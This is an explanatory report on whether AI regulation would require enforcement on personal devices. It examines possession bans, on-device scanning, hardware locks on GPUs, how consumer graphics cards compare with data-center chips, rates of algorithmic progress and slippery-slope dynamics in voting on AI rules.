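| Training limit | Owners and renters of 160 or more H100-equivalents, at most 100,000 at once | Scattered chips, as long as nobody gathers 160 of them | One more party has the model. Others must train their own, unless that party publishes it |
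| Release ban | Developers that have trained such a model | No public copies | The file spreads and nobody can recall it. The ban can still cover later models |
| Hub removal | A few hubs and the people who upload to them | Copies on other sites and private disks, if the aim is only to make the model harder to get | The hub can delete the file again, but earlier downloads remain |
| Possession ban | Potentially anyone with 60 gigabytes of storage | None if one user could do the harm; some if the aim is to have fewer users | One surviving copy can replace all the deleted ones, so the search has to start again |

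## What would it take to enforce AI rules on people's own devices?

Of those four rules, only a possession ban would be enforced in ordinary homes. Some critics think every serious AI rule eventually would be. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, Julian Togelius (2023) begins by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes uranium, centrifuges that few companies make, billions of dollars and thousands of people, so inspectors can look for bomb programs without watching the public. AI relies mostly on multiplying large matrices, which any computer can do.

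Togelius, a computer scientist, also describes AI as a loose collection of methods. Nobody knows which method will bring the next advance, and if a government restricts one, researchers will use another to get the same capability. An effective rule would therefore have to be very broad. Some authority would have to monitor what people compute on their laptops and phones, and stop whatever it currently defined as advanced AI. Togelius calls this "absolutely horrible", and sees no reason to accept any of it because he doesn't believe AI threatens humanity's existence.

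### What the argument assumes

A laptop can perform every operation in a frontier training run, but it would take far too long, since even an H100 would need thousands of years. Togelius suggests that many personal computers could share the work. The argument therefore holds only if a great many owners could pool their machines without anyone noticing, or if someone finds a method that needs far less computation. Either may turn out to be true, but neither follows from the fact that any computer can run the mathematics.

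Changes in AI methods would most weaken rules based on a model's number of parameters (roughly, its number of weights). Togelius notes that a future system might consist of many small models that communicate, or might keep much of its knowledge in ordinary databases. A compute threshold is less affected by such changes because it counts operations whatever the design. But it fails if the new method also needs much less compute, which is a real possibility because training methods keep getting more efficient.

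What enforcement would take also depends on what "effective" means. A rule that only needs to limit the few largest projects can leave hobbyists alone. Togelius also assumes that the authority has to stop the computation before it happens, whereas most criminal law punishes people afterwards and relies on the threat of punishment to deter others.

The argument does not apply, at least for now, to limits on frontier training, controls on chip sales, release bans and hub duties, because these rules apply mainly to companies. Togelius himself makes an exception for products, which he would regulate according to their purpose, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis. A bank regulator can ask how a lender's AI system scores applicants without looking at anyone's laptop.

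The argument that enforcing AI rules requires mass surveillance is much stronger against bans on keeping a model, modifying one at home or privately generating certain images, since these bans do apply to personal devices. Even so, they don't require the state to monitor everybody, because police already enforce possession laws without searching every house.

### Searching after suspicion

Britain has passed a law against possessing one kind of AI tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can include a file of model weights.

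AI-generated images of child abuse were already illegal to make or possess, but the models used to make them were not, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

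The offense applies only to tools that someone has made or adapted for this purpose. A person with a general image model on a gaming computer has not committed it, even if the model could produce illegal pictures after further training. The factsheet says the offense will not criminalize AI developers. People have a defense if they had no reason to suspect what they had, or if they received a tool unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. An internet provider that merely transmits the file is exempt, and a company that unknowingly stores it for a customer is exempt if it removes the file promptly on finding out. Section 72 does not require anyone to search people's files.

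The offense may not have taken effect yet. On August 25, 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the section as "prospective", meaning not in force. The Act requires a minister to set the starting date. Until then, the police can prosecute someone for the images but, according to the government, not for the adapted model.

Once the offense is in force, the police will probably find these models much as they find illegal images. A tip, a payment or an arrest for something else gives them grounds to seize a computer, and a specialist examines it. Online services provide other leads. In November, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, extended its rules on matching uploads against known abuse images to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. This kind of scanning checks only what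 people upload, not the rest of their disks.

A full search can expose almost everything on the computer, but the Act also gives border officers a narrower method. If an officer reasonably suspects that a traveler's device contains child abuse images, the officer can require the traveler to unlock it. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with a police database of millions of known images. The scan downloads nothing, and if it finds a match, the officer gets an alert without seeing the picture. But a traveler who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offense, and officers can then seize the device and copy everything on it.

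The scan searches only for known images, so it would not detect an AI model or new images, including any that a model has just produced. In trials where travelers could refuse, about 20 percent did. Officers examined 44 devices and got useful intelligence from 70 percent of them. They presumably had reasons for approaching these travelers, so this rate is a poor guide to what a scan of everyone at the airport would find.

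Enforcement of this kind will always be incomplete. The factsheet cites an estimate of up to 840,000 people in Britain with a sexual interest in children, most of whom the authorities have not identified. Someone who keeps an adapted model on a home computer and never trades anything may never give the police a reason to search. Laws against the images themselves have not stopped the supply from growing either. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, although better detection could explain some of the increase.

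The offense still lets the police act when they find the tool but no pictures, and it makes selling adapted models riskier. This is worthwhile because each offender caught means less abuse material, even if others escape. The same approach would be a poor safeguard against a model that one user could turn into a pandemic weapon, since the police would probably learn about that user too late.

Parliament did not extend the possession rule to every harmful image tool. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists section 72 next to an offense that covers making, adapting and supplying a tool but not possessing one. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), the Home Office's guidance for police on tools that make fake nude pictures, also concerns makers and suppliers. Those offenses don't cover people who only have such a tool on their computers, so the police have less reason to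 search for it.

In the United States, even a narrow rule against possession might be unconstitutional. A federal appeals court ruled in October that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real person, according to Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*. The judge, John Z. Lee, seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit precedents from 1969 and 2002. The ruling concerns images, so it doesn't settle whether a state could ban possessing a model. But if the Constitution protects keeping such images at home, prosecutors may struggle to justify punishing someone for keeping the software that made them.

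### Scanning everyone's files

The police need a suspect before they can search a computer, but a scanner on every device would find suspects by comparing people's files with a list of forbidden ones and reporting any matches. It might reveal nothing about most owners, but it would run on their devices even if they had done nothing suspicious.

Apple tried to build a careful version of on-device scanning. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against hashes of known child abuse images. These hashes stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30, and an employee would then look at the flagged pictures before Apple reported the account. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion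 per year.

Privacy groups' main objection was that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and the phone would search for those just as easily. Within weeks, researchers had also produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's private storage could create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for wider surveillance.

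The case for scanning on the device is strongest where messages are end-to-end encrypted, because the company carrying them can't read them. Checking images before they are encrypted may be the only way to stop known abuse images without weakening encryption for everyone. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues that blocking known images before upload can protect privacy as well as children. A check that only blocks an image exposes much less than one that reports the sender. Apple kept a feature that blurs nude pictures in children's messages and sends no report to the company. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* calls for nudity blockers on teenagers' phones.

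Apple's safeguards would not work well for AI models. The threshold of 30 matches kept false accusations rare because a few mistaken matches could not trigger a report. A forbidden model may be a single file, so the scanner would have to act on one match. An ordinary hash recognizes only exact copies, and people often modify open-weight models for innocent reasons. To recognize modified versions, the scanner would need a looser test, which would cause more false alarms.

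An example with invented figures shows how quickly these add up. Suppose that 100 million computers have a scanner and 1,000 of them contain a forbidden model. The scanner finds 90 percent of those models, and each year it wrongly flags one innocent owner in 10,000. It would produce 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so

900 ÷ 10,900 ≈ 8 percent

of the reports would be correct. The police would search about 12 computers for every offender they found. They could reduce the number of searches by asking for more evidence first, but collecting it would mean finding out more about each person on the list.

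### Licensing the buyers

A government could also control who buys the hardware rather than inspect people's files. Shops would ask for identification, and perhaps a license, before selling a powerful graphics card. The state would learn a buyer's name and address and what kind of computer they have, but not what they do with it.

This register could still be very large, since Nvidia alone has counted more than 100 million computers with its RTX chips. It would also go out of date unless owners reported private sales, as they do with cars. And it would reveal little, since a gamer and someone modifying a dangerous model might buy the same card.

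Recording only bulk purchases would cover few private individuals, since hardly anyone needs 200 graphics cards at home. But it would not help against a person who can do harm with one card. To stop that person, the state would need some way of judging people, and would have to refuse licenses to those it distrusts and take back the cards of anyone who loses a license.

### Building the rule into the machine

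A manufacturer could instead build a device that blocks whatever the rule forbids. Under one proposal from 2026, GPUs would load a model only if it came with a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. Nvidia's driver software, which most AI programs use, would check for the certificate. The proposal is modeled on the certificate that a browser checks when it opens a secure website.

Website certificates are an imperfect analogy for model safety certificates. A website's certificate helps the browser confirm that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection, but it doesn't show that the site's owners are honest. A safety certificate for a model would need an authority that can tell whether the model is dangerous, and nobody has a reliable test for that. The proposal suggests certifying integrity instead, so the GPU would run the version that the developer published and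 refuse altered copies. This would block models whose safeguards someone had removed, but it would also block a version that a hospital had adapted to its own records or one that a student had altered as an experiment. The rule could require certificates only for the most powerful models, which would spare most hobbyists.

How much the lock restricts the owner depends on whether it blocks or allows models that aren't on its list. If the GPU blocks only forbidden models, people can still run their own software, but an altered version of a forbidden model may get through. If the GPU runs only approved models, altered versions are easier to stop, but owners need permission to run a model they made. The GPU would also have to distinguish AI models from other programs that multiply matrices, such as games and physics simulations.

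Such a lock could work without surveillance by checking the certificate inside the computer and blocking the model without sending a report. No official would learn that the owner had tried to run it. In that respect it is less invasive than a police search. But owners lose control of something they have bought, and those with good reasons to run a blocked model have nobody to ask for an exception. A police officer can decide to leave a researcher alone, and a court can acquit someone, but a lock applies its rule automatically to everyone. Some computer owners say they would rather have slower hardware than a fast machine that blocks their instructions.

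Whoever can update the lock can also change the rule it enforces. An update might block a newly discovered dangerous model, or a program the government dislikes for political reasons, on millions of machines without a single search. If owners start removing the lock, the government may make removal an offense, and enforcing that would again require searching people's computers.

The longest-running lock of this kind protects banknotes. Since the 1990s, many color copiers have been designed not to copy them, and many notes carry a pattern of small circles that machines can detect. In 2004 a group of central banks announced that it had also developed detection software for computers, which companies could adopt voluntarily. Adobe had already added it to Photoshop, its image editor. The central banks said the software could not track what people did.

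Banknote detection is still in use and makes casual counterfeiting harder, but it has not ended counterfeiting with home equipment. In 2014 the US Secret Service said that almost 60 percent of the fake money recovered in the country over the previous year had come from inkjet and laser printers, up from less than 1 percent in 1995. Detection also interferes with some lawful uses, since American law allows pictures of money that are much larger or smaller than the real thing. Printers that block banknotes may also make everything else their owners print traceable, because many color laser printers add faint yellow dots to each page that can identify the printer.

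Nvidia's attempt to restrict its own graphics cards was less durable. To steer cards to gamers during a shortage, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 in February 2021 with a limit that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card slowed down when it detected the characteristics of the mining calculation, so Nvidia did not need to know who owned it. Within a month, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its driver that removed the limit in some cases. It introduced limits on more models that May, but a year later mining software could run on them at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit the following month.

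Nvidia's lock on cryptocurrency mining targeted one well-known calculation, and the company controlled both the chip and the driver, yet the lock held for only about 15 months. Miners had a strong financial reason to defeat it, and once someone had written the software, others only had to download it. A lock on AI models would face the same problem if enough people wanted to run the forbidden ones. The delay could still be useful if defenders used it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new model can find.

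American states are trying to require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. New York was the first to enact such a rule, according to *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Software would compare every design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject those that are too similar (Fortune, 2026). The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if a study group decides that the technology isn't ready. Violations will then cost $5,000 per product, according to News From The States.

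Lawmakers weakened California's bill, AB 2047, before passing it. The June version, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), banned the sale of any 3D printer without blocking technology. Lawmakers then added a waiting period until July 1, 2027, which Stevenson's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* (2026) describes as a way of avoiding all the technical problems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September as part of a package announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026), the main requirement can't begin until ASTM, a standards organization, has acted, and existing printers are exempt. Neither state's law has yet made a printer block anything.

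Gun parts are hard to detect because they often have the same shape as innocent parts. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. A strict detector would block the drill, while a lenient one would let some gun parts through. Supporters think the danger justifies the attempt. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) reports that police across California are recovering more printed guns and illegal parts. But before any printer had to have a lock, the number of untraceable guns of all kinds recovered as crime guns in the state fell by 37 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

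In *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls the California mandate print surveillance. Whether that is accurate depends on where the check takes place. A printer can compare designs with a library in its own memory without revealing to anyone what its owner makes. If it has to send each design to a company's server, the company can see everything that customers print, including inventions they haven't patented. Manufacturers may well prefer to check designs on a server because a library there is easier to keep up to date.

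Machines can recognize banknotes because there are few designs and central banks can add a mark for machines to find. AI models, like gun parts, are harder to recognize. A responsible AI developer could add a digital signature to its models, but someone making a dangerous model would leave it out. To stop unsigned models, a GPU would have to refuse everything without a signature, including harmless models that people had made themselves.

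Any lock a government chose would come too late for hardware already in use. California exempts existing 3D printers, and a rule for new GPUs would similarly leave more than 100 million older machines without a lock. Nvidia could try to add one through a driver update, but owners could avoid it by keeping the old driver. Plan A's idea of redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI would face the same delay. The government would have to wait years for the old cards to wear out, or take them from people who bought them legally.

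## How soon could consumer hardware do what now needs a data center?

Home graphics cards matter to a regulator only if they can do something dangerous. A good gaming card can already run models about as capable as the best ones from a year or so earlier. But training one of those models from scratch on the same card would take centuries with today's methods, though that time is falling fast. Owners could pool their machines over the internet, but so far people have trained only fairly small models this way.

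### Running a model at home

A computer runs a model fastest if the weights fit in the graphics card's own memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the most powerful gaming cards, has 32 gigabytes. A model with 40 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Epoch AI treats 40 billion weights as the limit for this card and 28 billion for the older RTX 4090, according to a copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki.

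In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that anyone with an RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 31 billion weights, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

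Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no estimate for gaming cards after the 2025 one, but that estimate can be checked against Epoch AI's scores for individual models. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives 144 points to an Alibaba model from February 2026 with 35 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, the best models had reached that level by the end of March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lag is 11 months, near the upper end of the 2025 estimate. The score is for the version on Alibaba's servers, and a copy compressed to fit on a gaming card would probably do slightly worse.

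Alibaba released the newest small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on December 4, 2026. *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI system, reports that it scores 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model under 150 billion weights, while Qwen3.8-27B scores 20. But in August, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) gave the older model a score of 52. Artificial Analysis must have changed its scale in between, so the new score can't be matched with a frontier model from 2025. On the August scale, Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one card, came within a point of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights.

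Test scores probably make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models of all sizes with closed ones. It finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't tune for. If public tests understate the lag of models for gaming cards by a similar amount, their true lag would be roughly 10 to 16 months.

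People with more memory can run much larger models. According to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a developer ran a model with 748 billion weights on a single RTX 4090 by also using a large amount of the computer's ordinary memory. Such models use only a small part of their weights for each word, so most of the file can stay in slower memory. But even at four bits per weight, the file takes up 374 gigabytes, far more than a normal gaming computer can hold in memory. The largest open-weight models need even more. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) describes one with 2.74 trillion weights, which at four bits each would fill the memory of 43 RTX 5090s.

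One card can also serve only a few users at a time. That is enough for someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, but running thousands of AI agents at once would still require something like a data center.

The short lag depends on companies that train models in data centers and then publish the weights. If they stopped publishing, home users would fall further behind every month. The Qwen model released in February 2026 was 11 months behind the frontier at the time, and anyone still relying on it in December was 20 months behind.

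### How a gaming card compares with an H100

Training a model is more demanding than running one, and data center chips have a larger advantage in training. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, except the prices, which come from Astral Codex Ten for the H100 and Epoch AI for the RTX 5090.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 210 trillion | 4.7 |
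| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
| Speed of that memory | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 1.9 |
| Connection to other chips | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 7 |
| Price | $40,000 | under $2,500 | at least 16 |

MIRI's researchers illustrated the narrow reach of their treaty by comparing H100s with the ordinary processors in consumer computers. An online critic objected that the prohibition would affect owners of gaming cards first, and that an H100 isn't thousands of times better than a gaming card. One of the researchers agreed that an H100 is probably less than ten times better than the best consumer cards, but still thought the comparison was fair because a ban on the best gaming cards would be tolerable, unlike a ban on laptops. The researcher guessed that H100s are between 3 and 300 times better than most laptops at AI work.

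AI training mostly uses special circuits for multiplying matrices, and the H100's are several times faster than a consumer chip's. Another commenter thought the two kinds of chip were about equally fast, at some 50 trillion operations a second, and differed mainly in memory. That is roughly true of general arithmetic, and the commenter partly conceded the H100's advantage in multiplying matrices.

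The gaming card does more than three times as many operations per dollar as the H100. Developers still prefer H100s because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange data constantly, and gaming cards would spend much of their time waiting for it. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data center GPUs were about three times faster than consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025 and will be about five times faster by 2035. It concludes that Chinese companies that stockpiled gaming cards could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but that the stockpile would probably amount to a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips. A warehouse full of gaming cards would need as much electricity and cooling as any other data center, so inspectors could look for it in the same way.

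### Training on a few cards

An RTX 5090 that runs for a year at 40 percent of its peak speed performs

2.1×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 2.6×10²¹ FLOP.

At that rate, it would take about 380 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

The best-known estimate of this effect comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted equations to results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023, to predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the year. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Later models did better than their size and data could explain, and Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to better methods. They found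 that the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three.

Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for each halving, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Closing a 380-fold gap takes about 8.6 halvings, so a one-year run on a single card would match today's 10²⁴ runs 3.6 to 10 years from now.

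*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, argues that if the computation needed for training falls to a third each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor must shrink at the same rate. The present limit in their proposal is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 76 RTX 5090s. At that rate, it would fall to a single RTX 5090 in four years. The researchers expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, which is one of their reasons for restricting research into better methods.

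The table shows how many years of progress it would take before a one-year run on gaming cards could match a larger run that uses today's methods. It assumes that the cards themselves don't improve and that eight cards in one computer lose no speed by working together.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | One card, to match 10²⁴ FLOP | Eight cards, to match 10²⁴ FLOP | One card, to match Grok 4 |
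|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8.6 years | 5.6 years | 17.5 years |
| Threefold | 5.4 years | 3.5 years | 11 years |
| Sixfold | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 6.8 years |
| Tenfold | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 5.3 years |

The rate of progress matters more than the number of cards. If progress is threefold a year, someone who buys seven extra cards can do the same work about two years sooner. If progress speeds up from threefold to tenfold a year, someone with one card can do it almost three years sooner without buying anything. The choice of arithmetic matters less, because 8-bit operations would make the card about twice as fast, which at threefold a year brings each date forward by about eight months.

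Newer work suggests a faster rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. It measures capability with a range of benchmarks, which are closer to what people use AI for than predicting the next word. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked estimates of this kind by looking for individual models that matched earlier ones with less training computation.

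*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports an even faster change, but in the price of running models, which fell by a factor of five to ten a year for a given benchmark result. Better hardware and economic forces such as competition caused part of that fall, so the tenfold row is best read as a pessimistic case.

Benchmark estimates have their own problem, because a model can now score higher by running longer on each question. A small model that matches an older, larger one may have needed less training but more computation for each answer. Someone running it on a single graphics card at home would then wait longer for each result.

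*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the best reason to expect slower progress on consumer hardware. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and learned to use more training data relative to model size. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger, and the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over the same period. Much of what looks like steady progress in methods may therefore be a benefit of scale. If so, someone who can afford only one or two graphics cards would miss most of that benefit, and the dates in the table would be too early.

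Faster hardware gains or sudden advances in methods could also bring the dates forward. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year. If gaming cards kept pace, the same money would buy 1.4 times the speed each year, and the 5.4 years would shrink to about four. As for methods, MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would remove 1.8 years from the threefold row at once, perhaps with little warning. Epoch AI thinks its index could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, at least in simulations. But the index can cover only models that somebody can test, so it would miss a secret breakthrough.

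Memory is a practical obstacle, though perhaps a temporary one. By common rules of thumb, the best model that 2.6×10²¹ FLOP can train has about 4.7 billion weights. Standard training methods need around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 75 gigabytes in total, which is more than twice what an RTX 5090 has. The owner could train a smaller model for longer or keep part of the data in the computer's main memory. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues on training models with more than 100 billion weights on a single GPU. Such a method gets around the memory shortage but doesn't make the card faster.

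Reaching the 10²⁴ mark at home would not in itself be alarming. MIRI's researchers estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, took about 5×10²⁴ FLOP. People can already download it, so a hobbyist who trained something weaker in 2032 would add little to what is public. MIRI set its limit low partly because better methods would make later models trained within it more capable. For someone who thinks that danger begins well above Grok 4, the last column of the table is the relevant one, and the waits would be even longer than it shows.

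### Training across scattered machines

A group of owners doesn't have to wait for one card to become powerful enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a run over several places. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the work across its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors supply the computers. An early example is INTELLECT-1, a model from 2024 with 10 billion weights, trained on about a trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, which gives

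6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6×10²² FLOP.

That is about one eight-thousandth of the Grok 4 run. Larger decentralized runs have followed, but Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the biggest successful one reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If the frontier means a run like Grok 4's, 0.1 percent is 5×10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's limit. The contributors also used specialized AI chips, but in different locations. Gaming cards are starting to appear in such projects. Backlist's *Pluralis is training an open model on consumer GPUs* describes a coordinated run that combines RTX 4090s and 5090s with professional cards.

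Slow connections are the main obstacle. In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the weights after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Two H100s with a direct link can transfer that in half a second, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need more than four hours. Decentralized projects greatly reduce this traffic by letting each group of machines train alone for many steps before exchanging compressed corrections. However, the groups' copies of the weights diverge between exchanges, and each machine needs enough memory (of which phones have very little) to hold its share of the model.

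Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but not in secret.

The share would be much smaller if raw speed were all that mattered. About 190,000 RTX 5090s could perform as many operations in a year as Grok 4's training run took. Most people have slower cards, but even if the average were a fifth as fast, about a million would be enough, or 1 percent of the computers with RTX graphics that Nvidia had counted by early 2024. Plan A's higher figure presumably reflects losses from slow connections and limited memory, and perhaps a frontier run larger than Grok 4's. It could therefore fall sharply if researchers found better ways to train over the internet.

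More efficient training would also reduce the share. Alexander worries mainly that the world will produce more consumer hardware, and expects its total computing power to double by the mid-2030s unless AI sets off an economic boom. But if training methods improved threefold each year, they would reduce the share more in one year than that doubling would in a decade. After three years, the 5 to 10 percent needed for today's frontier model would fall to 0.2 to 0.4 percent. A government might hide a project of that size among its own citizens' machines, or criminals might assemble one from hacked computers. Plan A would also slow progress in training methods, so its estimate should stay accurate for longer if the plan works than if nobody adopts it.

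Scattered machines are much better suited to running models than to training them, because one computer can answer a request without waiting for the others. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) estimates that using the idle AI hardware in American homes and offices would immediately add 30 to 40 percent to the country's capacity for running AI. A limit on inference that covered only data centers would not apply to any of that hardware.

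### When it helps that the frontier moves too

Better methods are available to large companies as well as to people at home, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish an access effect, which lets more people train a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, which gives everyone a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders can therefore keep reaching new abilities first, even as the old ones spread.

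Spending on computing is also growing at the biggest developers, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If methods improve threefold a year and a company also quadruples its spending each year, then after three years the owner of one card could train as if it were 27 times faster. The company's effective computing would have grown by a factor of 27 × 64, or about 1,700, so its lead over the home user would be 64 times larger.

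Spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and five more years of such growth would bring that to about $40 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. When spending levels off, the company's lead over home users will grow more slowly, but better methods alone won't let home users catch up, since the company can use them too.

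A growing lead is reassuring when the danger is falling behind, as Plan A assumes it is with secret projects on hidden chips. It also helps defenders in computer security, but only if their fixes reach users in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 did this despite being six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber tests.

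The lead helps much less where harm requires only a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide someone through making a pandemic virus stays just as dangerous when companies have models a thousand times better, though the better models might speed up vaccines or help detect an outbreak. MIRI's researchers also fear such a threshold, because an AI able to destroy humanity would only have to be built once.

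Even then, a lead gives some warning, because a dangerous ability will probably show up first in a large company's model, which the company and the government can test. How much time they have after that depends largely on whether anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model. If someone does, home users could be running one in about a year. If nobody publishes or steals the weights, a person with one card would have to train the model. Training a model like Grok 4 on one card would take about 11 years of progress at the threefold rate, or about five at the tenfold rate.

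## Would enforcement spread to consumer GPUs?

A rule on data centers could make a later rule on gaming cards easier to pass. By the time a single gaming card can do something that a government wants to prevent, people may have lived with the data center rule for years. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), a law review article, uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision that someone might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that person opposes. This can happen even when the two decisions are easy to tell apart, so a majority may vote to regulate both data centers and gaming cards at home while seeing the difference clearly.

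### A vote in two steps

In an enforcement-need slippery slope, people flout a mild rule, which creates support for harsher enforcement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of the argument, describes a hypothetical country where marijuana is legal. Voters can keep it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Any change needs 55 percent of the vote, because political systems tend to favor existing law.

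The table keeps the percentages from the marijuana example, but its three policies are no AI rule, a data-center rule and a consumer-device rule.

| Group | Share | Order of preference | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No rule, data center, device | Leave computing alone |
| 2 | 20% | No rule, device, data center | A rule is a mistake, but a rule that people ignore is worse |
| 3 | 20% | Data center, no rule, device | Inspect big companies and stay out of people's homes |
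| 4 | 10% | Data center, device, no rule | Inspect big companies, but any rule is better than none |
| 5 | 10% | Device, no rule, data center | Control everyone's hardware or don't bother |
| 6 | 30% | Device, data center, no rule | Control as much as possible |

If someone proposes the device rule at the start, it gets only 50 percent, from groups 4, 5 and 6, and fails. The data-center rule gets 60 percent, from groups 3, 4 and 6, and becomes law. When someone then proposes the device rule again, it gets 60 percent, from groups 2, 5 and 6. Going back to no rule would then get only 50 percent. Nobody has changed their mind, but group 3 has helped bring about the result it likes least.

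The outcome depends on the voters in group 2, who think an AI rule is slightly unwise but that leaving it unenforced is very unwise. Volokh gives William Howard Taft as an example. Taft opposed Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol, before it began because he expected it to be nearly impossible to enforce. Once it was law, he was willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

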